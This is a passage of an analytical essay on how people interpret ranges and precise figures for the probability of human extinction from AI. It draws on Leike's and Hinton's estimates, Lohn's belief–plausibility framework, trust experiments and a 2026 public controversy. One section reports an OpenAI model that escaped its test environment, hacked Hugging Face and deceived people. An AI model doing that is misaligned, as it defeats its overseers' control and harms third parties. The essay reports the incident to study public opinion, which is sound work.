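A range may be a margin around a best guess, like Ord's 3 to 30 percent around one in ten. It may also describe disagreement between people. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, though any one expert may have been quite sure of her own figure. Or a speaker may be refusing to choose, and give a range so wide that hardly anyone could object to it.

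In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer was between about 15 and 17 percent, allowing for sampling error, but the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. A newspaper that printed "15 to 17 percent" would make researchers seem to agree about the danger, although that range only shows how precisely the survey measured their average.

It is also unclear what a margin around one person's probability means. A range around a subjective probability can only describe the speaker, whereas a range around a temperature shows where the true value probably lies. The speaker may have no settled view about betting prices between the two ends, or her answer may change from day to day, as Christiano's did.

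### Leike's 10 to 90 percent

Lists of p(doom) figures give Jan Leike's as 10 to 90 percent, a range that his interviewer gave first. Rob Wiblin interviewed him in August 2023 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Leike was then head of alignment at OpenAI, leading its work on making AI systems do what people intend. When Wiblin asked for his probability of a very bad outcome from AI, Leike said he didn't find the question useful, because his answer would depend more on his mood than on anything in the world. He thought an accurate figure would have to account for a huge number of possible futures, and that it was more important to ask how much people could improve their chances. Wiblin then offered his own guess, "more than 10% and less than 90%", and Leike said he would probably give that range too.

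A listener who takes this range as a margin around a best guess will infer 50 percent, which neither man said. Leike sounded more hopeful than that, telling Wiblin that his team's plan for aligning AI was pretty likely to work. That doesn't give us a number, because he also thought the future could go badly even if AI was well aligned, for example if companies used it to pursue profit at everyone else's expense.

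The range does exclude some estimates. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is far below it, and Yampolskiy's strings of nines are above it. In the same interview, Leike said he had looked at a paper of Yampolskiy's arguments that alignment is impossible and hadn't found them persuasive.

Wiblin said he was happy to leave the range so wide because moving within it wouldn't much affect his day-to-day decisions. A risk above 10 percent made the problem incredibly important to work on, he said, and a risk below 90 percent left some hope. On this account, the ends of the range mark roughly where he might start to behave differently and have little to do with how accurately he can estimate the danger.

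### Hinton's 10 to 20 percent

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on AI, has given ranges of very different widths for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. When an interviewer asked him in March 2023 whether he could put a number on it, he laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. He added only that it was not inconceivable. Every probability lies within that range, so he was politely declining to answer.

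In a later broadcast interview, reported by Fortune, he said the probability of AI taking control from people was very likely between 1 and 99 percent. He then narrowed this to "sort of 10% to 20%", which he called a "wild guess", and said he happened to agree with Elon Musk on that range.

Hinton often says 10 to 20 percent, but on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025 he said "that's just gut" (transcript by The Singju Post). He thought it extreme to expect people to stay in control, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun does, or to be sure that AI will wipe everyone out, as Yudkowsky is. He said he didn't know where between those positions to put the probability. Heard without that explanation, "10 to 20 percent" sounds like the view of someone who has considered 5 percent and 30 percent and rejected both, which Hinton doesn't claim to have done.

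A year earlier, Hinton had given two figures at a question-and-answer session. His own impression was that the risk was above 50 percent, but his view, all things considered, was 10 to 20 percent. That range excludes his own impression and is far too narrow to be a margin of error around it. It makes more sense as a rough compromise between his impression and the views of people who disagree with him.

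He has also given the same range for two different events. In the interview that Fortune reported, he was talking about AI taking over, but on the podcast he was talking about AI wiping us out. A takeover might leave people alive, so it must be at least as likely as a takeover that kills everyone. Giving 10 to 20 percent for both isn't strictly inconsistent, but it suggests that he uses the numbers to mean something like "much too likely to ignore".

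Hinton's range is one-eighth as wide as Leike's, yet he seems no surer of the answer. A listener can therefore infer little about a speaker's confidence from the width of a range unless she knows how the speaker chose its ends.

### Whether people trust a speaker who gives a range

Public bodies often worry that people will stop trusting a number if they learn how uncertain it is. The best-known test of this is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on topics such as immigration and global warming, given with no mention of uncertainty, with a numerical range, or with a warning in words.

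People noticed the uncertainty when they were told about it, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Words may have reduced trust more because they leave readers to imagine how wrong a figure might be, whereas a range gives limits. This favours stating a p(doom) as "5 to 30 percent" rather than "about 15 percent, though that's very uncertain". But the evidence is indirect, because the participants were judging facts that somebody had tried to measure. They may have assumed that a statistician had calculated the range, and nobody can calculate one for extinction in the same way.

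An older set of experiments suggests that a small overall effect on trust could be the sum of two opposite effects. For *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, Johnson and Slovic (1995) ran three studies, each with between 180 and 272 residents of Eugene, Oregon. Participants read invented news stories about environmental health risks, and some of the stories gave a range of risk estimates. To some readers, a government agency that discussed its uncertainty seemed both more honest and less competent. An AI researcher who gives a range could therefore gain or lose trust, depending on whether her audience doubts her honesty or her competence.

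Johnson and Slovic presented these findings as preliminary. They also found that readers' general attitudes to risk seemed to matter more than how the story presented uncertainty. Readers found a stated risk of one in a million less credible than a risk of one in a thousand, which is a problem for anyone whose honest range for extinction begins near zero.

The psychologists Løhre, Teigen and colleagues (2019) studied how people interpret ranges in climate forecasts. A forecast that the sea will rise by between 20 and 100 centimetres is more likely to prove right than a forecast of between 50 and 60. A scientist can therefore be more certain of the wide range, but giving it also suggests that she knows less. *Climate Scientists' Wide Prediction Intervals May Be More Likely but Are Perceived to Be Less Certain* reports six experiments in which people associated wide ranges with uncertainty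 more often than with certainty, though their answers depended partly on how the question was worded.

Forecasters who give a wide range seem unsure. Measurements can eventually show that a climate scientist's range for future sea level was right, but no outcome can show that a range for the probability of extinction was right.

Forecasters may lose little credibility by giving a range. In experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, a modest range made no clear difference to their credibility, and investors in Du and colleagues' experiments preferred a range to an exact figure. Nobody seems to have tested a range as wide as Leike's.

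### Belief and Plausibility

Like a single number, a range doesn't show how much evidence the speaker has. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes that experts report the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. It uses two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for reasoning with incomplete evidence: belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

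Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. At least one face in six has a star, so your Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6. At least two faces have no star, which leaves a Plausibility of 4/6. If asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the unseen faces. If you looked at them, all three numbers would become the same.

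The evidence for a claim and the evidence against it needn't add up to 100 percent, as the probabilities that it is true and false must. Lohn imagines a witness, reliable 80 percent of the time, who accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies a Belief of 80 percent in his guilt. The other 20 percent isn't evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right man.

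Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. To get a probability, he divides *C* by *C* + *N*, which leaves out ignorance. The table applies this to the die and to two views of extinction from AI.

| View | [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
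|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die with three unseen faces | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| An expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert with almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The two experts give the same probability because 0.25 out of 1 and 0.001 out of 0.004 are both a quarter. An official who heard "25 percent" from each of them would not know how different their views were. The first expert thinks that she knows everything relevant and that the outcome is still a matter of chance, so there would be little point in paying her to do more research, whereas the second still has almost everything to find out.

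Lohn also uses the method to examine what people disagree about. In one study, sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent and worried participants put it at 25 percent. These figures could come from the views [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which would give both groups the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against it was and how much they didn't know. Lohn doubts that this was the case. The worried group was impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, so it probably did see more evidence for catastrophe.

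The formula for the probability is the weak point because it assumes that the unknown part would divide in the same proportion as the known part. That is reasonable for a die when you have seen half its faces, but the ignorant expert in the table is extrapolating from 0.4 percent of the evidence. If she split her ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead, her probability would be 49.9 percent. The result is even stranger for an expert with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. If her view is [0.25, 0, 0.75], the formula gives a probability of 100 percent. Lohn suggests that an expert like this might say "25 percent probability" when she means that her Belief is 25 percent.

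Combining experts' views is harder still. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If they assign the remaining probability to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent, because each adds evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to 3 percent under one standard rule and 4.2 percent under another. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. When experts have read the same articles, as people who study AI risk often have, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, which gives about 17 percent for the pair with no ignorance. He admits that such variation between methods is an important shortcoming.

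Belief and Plausibility are sometimes the two ends of a range, although Lohn warns that they don't always mark the limits of the probability when experts conflict. Reading the two famous ranges this way is still instructive. Leike's 10 to 90 percent becomes [0.1, 0.1, 0.8], which is mostly ignorance and fits what he told Wiblin fairly well. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent becomes [0.1, 0.8, 0.1]. This would make him 80 percent certain that AI won't wipe us out, which is hard to reconcile with his saying that he simply doesn't know.

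Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. The answers will still be guesses, and he says they could be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice giving them. His main claim is that they would make the uncertainty easier to discuss. That seems right, and the questions are worth asking even if nobody turns the answers into numbers.

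### What happens to the two ends

A range contains two numbers, and both can be falsely precise. Someone who says "8.3 to 27.6 percent" claims to know the limits of her uncertainty to within a tenth of a percentage point, which is harder to believe than a single estimate of 16.2 percent. Lohn's ignorant expert has the same problem. If she lowered her certainty that there will be no catastrophe from 0.003 to 0.002, her probability of catastrophe would rise from 25 to 33 percent, though she could hardly tell those two degrees of certainty apart.

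A range produced by a calculation can also be too narrow. Carlsmith's later estimate lay above the whole range that comes from changing the probability of each of his six steps by five percentage points. Rounding the ends of a range and saying "roughly" removes the excess digits, but the speaker still has to make the range wide enough.

Other people may then quote just one end. The description of Hinton's podcast episode, DOAC's *Godfather of AI*, says he will explain why there is "a real 20% chance" of human extinction. It omits the lower end and his admission that the range was all gut feeling. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) gave Hinton's range in full but reported that Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%". By Hinton's account the two men agree, yet a reader could easily think Musk is more worried. The phrase "as high as" does at least show that 20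 percent is an upper limit.

A wider range gives people who quote it more numbers to choose from. Someone could defensibly report the range Leike accepted as "OpenAI's head of alignment says the risk could be 90 percent" or "OpenAI's head of alignment says the risk could be as low as 10 percent." People who hear the whole range may also favour whichever end suits their existing views. A speaker can make both problems less likely by including a best guess, as Ord did, which gives anyone who wants a single number a fair one to use.

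Changes to a range are also easy to misread. Hinton used to give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and in December 2024 he said "10% to 20%" for extinction within three decades. The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported this as an increase in the risk. That may well be right, since he also said AI was advancing much faster than he had expected. But the lower end was still 10 percent, so he may have become more worried, less sure, or both.

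The most serious objection to a very wide range is that it may not help anyone decide. Suppose a policy would cost £300 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing £1,000 billion. It is worth the money if the probability of the disaster is above 30 percent. Hinton's whole range is below that, so on his estimate the policy should not be adopted. Leike's range extends to both sides of 30 percent, and the policy would save £100 billion on average at the bottom of it and £900 billion at the top. A cautious government would adopt the policy because of the top figure, while a thrifty one could cite the bottom figure and refuse. The decision then depends on the government's attitude to risk and not on the expert's estimate.

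If the policy cost only £50 billion, Leike's range would be enough to justify it. But a government considering whether to halt AI development, at enormous cost, might need a narrower answer than Leike thought he could give.

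## How prior scepticism changes the effect of an exact number

Many people doubt that AI could cause human extinction, or distrust the people who say so, before they hear a percentage. A doubter who hears "16.2 percent" might ignore the decimal because she already thinks the speaker is guessing. Or she might trust the speaker less, because she thinks only someone trying to impress her would state a guess to a tenth of a percent.

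The same reasoning can lead a listener to trust a speaker more or less after hearing a decimal, depending on who she thinks uses decimals. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that he knows his subject, and that experts give a decimal 30 percent of the time and bluffers 10 percent of the time. When she hears one, she should raise the chance that he knows his subject to 75 percent. If she thinks bluffers use decimals as often as experts do, she learns nothing from hearing one. If she thinks bluffers use them three times as often as experts, she should lower the chance to 25 percent. She may also ignore the decimal because her mind is nearly made up. If she starts out 99 percent sure that he is bluffing, and assumes the original rates of 30 and 10 percent, she should still be 97 percent sure after hearing it.

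Experiments on advertisements and company announcements mostly suggest that sceptical people ignore precision. There is less evidence that they respond negatively to it. None of the experiments used a probability of extinction.

### Sceptical consumers and green claims

Xie and Kronrod (2012), in *Is the devil in the details*, ran four experiments to test whether precise numbers in environmental advertising claims make the advertiser seem more competent. Precise numbers tended to have this effect on consumers with little advertising scepticism, who found them more informative and scientific. Highly sceptical consumers responded less, but those who knew little about the environmental issue were still impressed.

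The people who resisted were therefore those who both distrusted advertising and knew something about the subject. This is plausibly because they could judge the claim on its merits, while sceptics who knew nothing about the subject had little to go on except the advertiser's wording. Xie and Kronrod found only that some sceptics weren't impressed by precision, whereas the professional negotiators thought less of a seller for quoting cents.

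If the same pattern holds for extinction, a sceptical computer scientist would ignore the ".2" in 16.2 percent, while a sceptical voter who has read nothing about AI might find 16.2 percent more scientific than "about 15". The pattern may not hold, because nobody can measure the probability of extinction the way a company can measure how much electricity its factory saves. Ordinary Americans also found a cancer risk slightly less believable when it had decimals. And a source can seem competent without being believed, as when a consumer thinks that a company is run by clever people but still suspects it of misleading her.

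Other research on green advertising seems at first to contradict this. Ganz and Grimes (2018), in *How claim specificity can improve claim credibility in green advertising*, compared specific claims with vague ones. According to the marketing publication WARC, they found specific claims more credible across a broad range of product categories and concluded that specific information can reduce scepticism.

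A claim can be specific without being very precise. "Made from 80 percent recycled plastic" is much more specific than "kind to the planet", but changing 80 to 80.3 adds almost no useful detail. "A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years" is also more specific than "AI is dangerous", because it includes an outcome and a time frame. A speaker with a sceptical audience would probably gain more by giving the time frame, the conditions and a reason than by adding a digit.

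### A rumour and a dishonest power company

A listener may doubt that a speaker knows the answer or is telling the truth. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, tested these doubts separately, using finer units instead of extra digits. They first confirmed that finer units seem more exact. When 90 students read that a construction project would take "1 year", the earliest and latest finish dates they thought possible were an average of 140 days apart, compared with 84 days when they read "52 weeks".

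In the next experiment, 128 people read that a carmaker would launch a new kind of car in "2 years" or "104 weeks". Some learned that the estimate came from the company's chief research officer, who was known for planning projects well, and others that it was a rumour from a car fans' website. All of them rated the chance of a launch on schedule from 1 to 7, and estimated how many months late the car would be if it was delayed.

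| Source | On schedule, "2 years" | On schedule, "104 weeks" | Delay, "2 years" | Delay, "104 weeks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief research officer | 3.3 | 4.0 | 17.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Fan website | 3.4 | 2.8 | 17.4 months | 13.8 months |

People expected a much shorter delay when the research officer gave the time in weeks. When the fan website gave the time, the unit made no reliable difference to either answer. The drop from 3.4 to 2.8 could easily be due to chance, though it looks like a penalty for false precision. The estimates of delay moved the other way, in the website's favour. Each group had only about 32 people, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest penalty.

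To test the effect of doubts about honesty, Zhang and Schwarz asked 65 people to imagine a long power cut. The power company promised to restore electricity within "4 days" or "96 hours". Some participants read that the company had spent 11 years on a list of the most trustworthy firms, and others that it had repeatedly falsified its financial reports. People gave the trustworthy company a 43 percent chance of restoring power at least a day early when it said "4 days", but only 17 percent when it said "96 hours". They assumed that it had a reason for counting in hours. When the company was dishonest, the choice of unit had no reliable effect on their estimates.

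The conversational account of precision predicts this, because on that account listeners read meaning into extra detail only while they trust the speaker to say what he knows. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody has grounds for a p(doom) sees every forecaster of extinction as being like the fan website. Someone who thinks AI companies spread fear to sell their products sees those companies as being like the dishonest power company. Neither person should care much whether the figure is 16 or 16.2 percent.

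### People who know that precision is a trick

A precise number can influence people even when they suspect it is a trick. In *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic*, Thorsteinson (2021) asked 292 people to imagine that an employer had offered them a salary of $40,000 or $39,982. He warned some of those with the precise offer that companies may use overly exact figures to discourage applicants from asking for more, and told them that they suspected this company of doing so.

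On average, people said they would counter the round offer with $46,416 and the precise one with $43,800. Those who had read the warning would ask for $43,372, so knowing about the tactic did not protect them.

Thorsteinson gave a stronger warning in a second study, with 147 students. Some read that a friend at the company had told them the company trained its interviewers to use precise offers in this way. These students would have asked for $44,278, compared with $52,393 for students who received the round offer. In a third study, 221 people knew they currently earned $49,000 and considered an offer of $50,000 or $49,982. The gap between counteroffers to the two offers shrank to about $1,000, probably because people had a better idea of what they were worth, but the warning still made no reliable difference.

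The warning did make people more willing to negotiate. In the first study, 29 percent of those given a round offer would have asked for more money, as would 40 percent of those given a precise offer and 57 percent of those given both a precise offer and the warning. In the third, among people who knew about the tactic, 92 percent would have challenged a precise offer and 75 percent would have challenged a round one. The second study found no such difference.

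These results partly conflict with those of Zhang and Schwarz, whose participants stopped responding to precision once they doubted the source. This may be because the studies asked different questions. People's predictions about a power cut depend on whether they believe the company, but their counteroffers also depend on what they think the employer will accept, and they may still expect a manipulative employer to be stubborn. Ratings of the employer's competence did not explain the effect in any of Thorsteinson's studies. Ratings of the offer's fairness explained some of it, though not in the same conditions each time.

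A person who distrusts a p(doom) might therefore move her own estimate towards it and also become keener to argue with the speaker. A researcher might conclude that the exact number had worked if he measured only her estimate, or that it had backfired if he measured only her trust in the speaker. This is speculative because, unlike a job applicant negotiating pay, someone who hears a p(doom) doesn't have to reply with a number of her own.

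### Reading a range to suit yourself

A doubter can accept a range and still treat the values she prefers as the most likely. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews affected which values in a range they thought likely, even after the researchers controlled for skill with numbers and at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

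If an AI researcher says "between 5 and 30 percent", a doubter might assume that the answer is probably close to 5 and settle on 7, while somebody who already fears AI might settle on 28. Both figures fit what she said, but one is four times the other. With Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, the two listeners could differ by a factor of two at most, and with the range Leike accepted, by a factor of nine. Speakers who are more open about their uncertainty therefore leave listeners more room to choose a figure that suits their existing views.

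A best guess would leave a doubter less room to choose a value. A single figure such as 16.2 percent offers no choice of values, so a doubter has to accept it, reject it or decide that it doesn't matter. Dieckmann and colleagues studied only ranges, so their results don't show whether hearing a single figure moves a doubter any closer to the speaker's view.

### What people doubt about extinction from AI

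The doubts people express about AI and extinction often have little to do with probability. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 31 percent of a sample of Americans disagreed with the statement, and sorts their reasons into themes.

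The most common reason, given by 36 percent of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, and many of them named climate change. Another 23 percent simply denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent said that it wasn't a threat yet. About 9 percent said people would control AI, often because people program it. Only about 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction. (Some people gave several reasons.)

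The statement contained no number, so nobody could complain about decimals. But a decimal would probably not affect most of these people anyway. Somebody who wants the government to deal with climate change first will probably feel the same about 16 percent and 16.2 percent. Those who think a programmed machine can't do anything unexpected seem sceptical and not very knowledgeable. They most resemble the sceptics whom Xie and Kronrod found still open to precise numbers, although they might also reject any figure above zero.

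Some people may resist the subject itself. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children did best. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The study appeared in November 2025, before a warning about extinction became one of the most widely read posts of 2026, so audiences may have changed since.

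### The poll in which expert opinion did worst

AI Impacts has polled the American public as well as AI researchers. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again.

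In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising estimates, worse even than a dummy argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

Participants in the polls may have lowered their estimates because they trust AI experts. A reader who commented on the results suggested this, and it is a better explanation than public distrust of experts. The argument said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24 percent and a median of 11, so most of them learned that the experts were less worried than they were. Someone who trusts experts should lower her estimate when she hears that.

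Five percent was also the median answer in the 2023 survey of researchers, but the mean was 16.2 percent. If the argument had used the mean, the experts' figure would have been above the median participant's starting estimate and might have led many participants to raise their estimates. The choice between the median and the mean, both correct summaries, could affect an audience far more than including a decimal place does.

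The ranking of the arguments is also very uncertain. If the 500 people were divided evenly, about 45 read each argument. At the overall rates, about nine of them would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them. Different answers from two or three people could move an argument several places. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and didn't check it carefully for errors. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

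The first of the four polls may be more relevant to sceptical audiences. In it, AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. Sceptics already have counterarguments in mind, so a warning may lower their estimates too, whatever number it contains.

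### The executives and the escaped agents

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women reacted to scripts about the risks of AI. The script tested in late July 2026 argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. The liberals found this fairly convincing, but the conservatives did not.

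For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked the company Hugging Face and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. What they had treated as conjecture now seemed real to them, and the researchers call the effect on opinion sizable.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of citing events rather than authority, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by admitting that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are also too small to measure an effect precisely. The attack wasn't an attempt to kill anyone, so it made loss of control more believable without showing how likely extinction is.

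People who thought the executives were speculating, or had something to sell, would have had the same reason to distrust a percentage from them, however exact it was. These doubters seem to want evidence they can judge without taking an executive's word for the danger, such as the Hugging Face attack. Participants in the July groups backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people didn't need to accept any probability to support safety rules.

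### "Over 10 percent" in September 2026

In September 2026, a rough p(doom) reached a far larger audience than such figures usually do. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly with an estimate of over 10 percent. He wrote that Coxon was right, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also said current risks are low.

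*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another insider, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, agreed. He said AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. A top Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

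Axios reports that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. These accusations are nearly opposite, since the first assumes that he let slip what he believes and the second that he said it for financial gain. Neither is a complaint that the number is too exact, and "over 10 percent" is very inexact.

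Coxon expected to be accused of marketing and wrote "This is not a marketing stunt", as quoted in PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also said he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, though not of accuracy. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic and couldn't make the same defence, but someone trying to attract investors would be unlikely to say "we have no plan".

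A determined sceptic who thinks the warnings are marketing can fit most of these facts into that theory. If senior staff are more worried, that may be because they know more. But they presumably also own more shares, so the sceptic would expect them to warn more loudly. One reader of the computer scientist Cal Newport's blog argued that the big companies want fear to bring in regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. Another replied that the cost of building these systems already shuts out most of those rivals.

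A reader who doubts an estimate of the risk from AI may still treat it as evidence about the company it comes from, as Newport does in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He says he doesn't believe that agents based on large language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he has little reason to accept Hubinger's estimate of "over 10 percent". But he takes Hubinger to be sincere, and is furious that people who think their work might kill everyone continue with it. A more exact figure might have made him angrier, because it would have sounded as if Anthropic had calculated the odds and carried on.

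Supporters and critics may also have understood the same number differently. Axios points out that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, whereas other people hear it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Boeing's figure would come from engineers who understand aircraft and have crash records to study. Hubinger stated his number very roughly, but someone who hears it this way still assumes it has a similar basis, which it doesn't. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objects on more practical grounds that Coxon doesn't say what people are supposed to do about the danger.

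Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, and the number can't explain why so many people listened. Hinton had been giving 10 to 20 percent for years, and when Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, his post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed, because Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies were building. In one recent survey, 64 percent said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. He says this can happen whether or not the claim is true, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that his warning was more credible than earlier ones.

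### What a direct test would need

None of these AI studies varied the precision of a stated probability, and there may be no experiment that does so for extinction. Researchers could run one by first asking people how much they trust AI experts and how much they know about AI, then telling some of them that an expert puts the chance of extinction at 16 percent and others that she puts it at 16.2 percent. They would need to ask separately whether the expert seemed competent, whether she seemed honest and what participants now thought the chance was, because the salary studies suggest these answers can move in different directions.

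Finding enough people would be harder. If one decimal place lowered believability by 0.11 points, as in the kidney cancer experiment, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.15, researchers would need about 3,500 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. They would need about 14,000, even with equal numbers of sceptics and non-sceptics, to detect a 0.11-point difference in the effect between the two groups. With 500 participants, as in the main AI Impacts poll, they could expect to detect only an overall effect of about 0.3 points or more.
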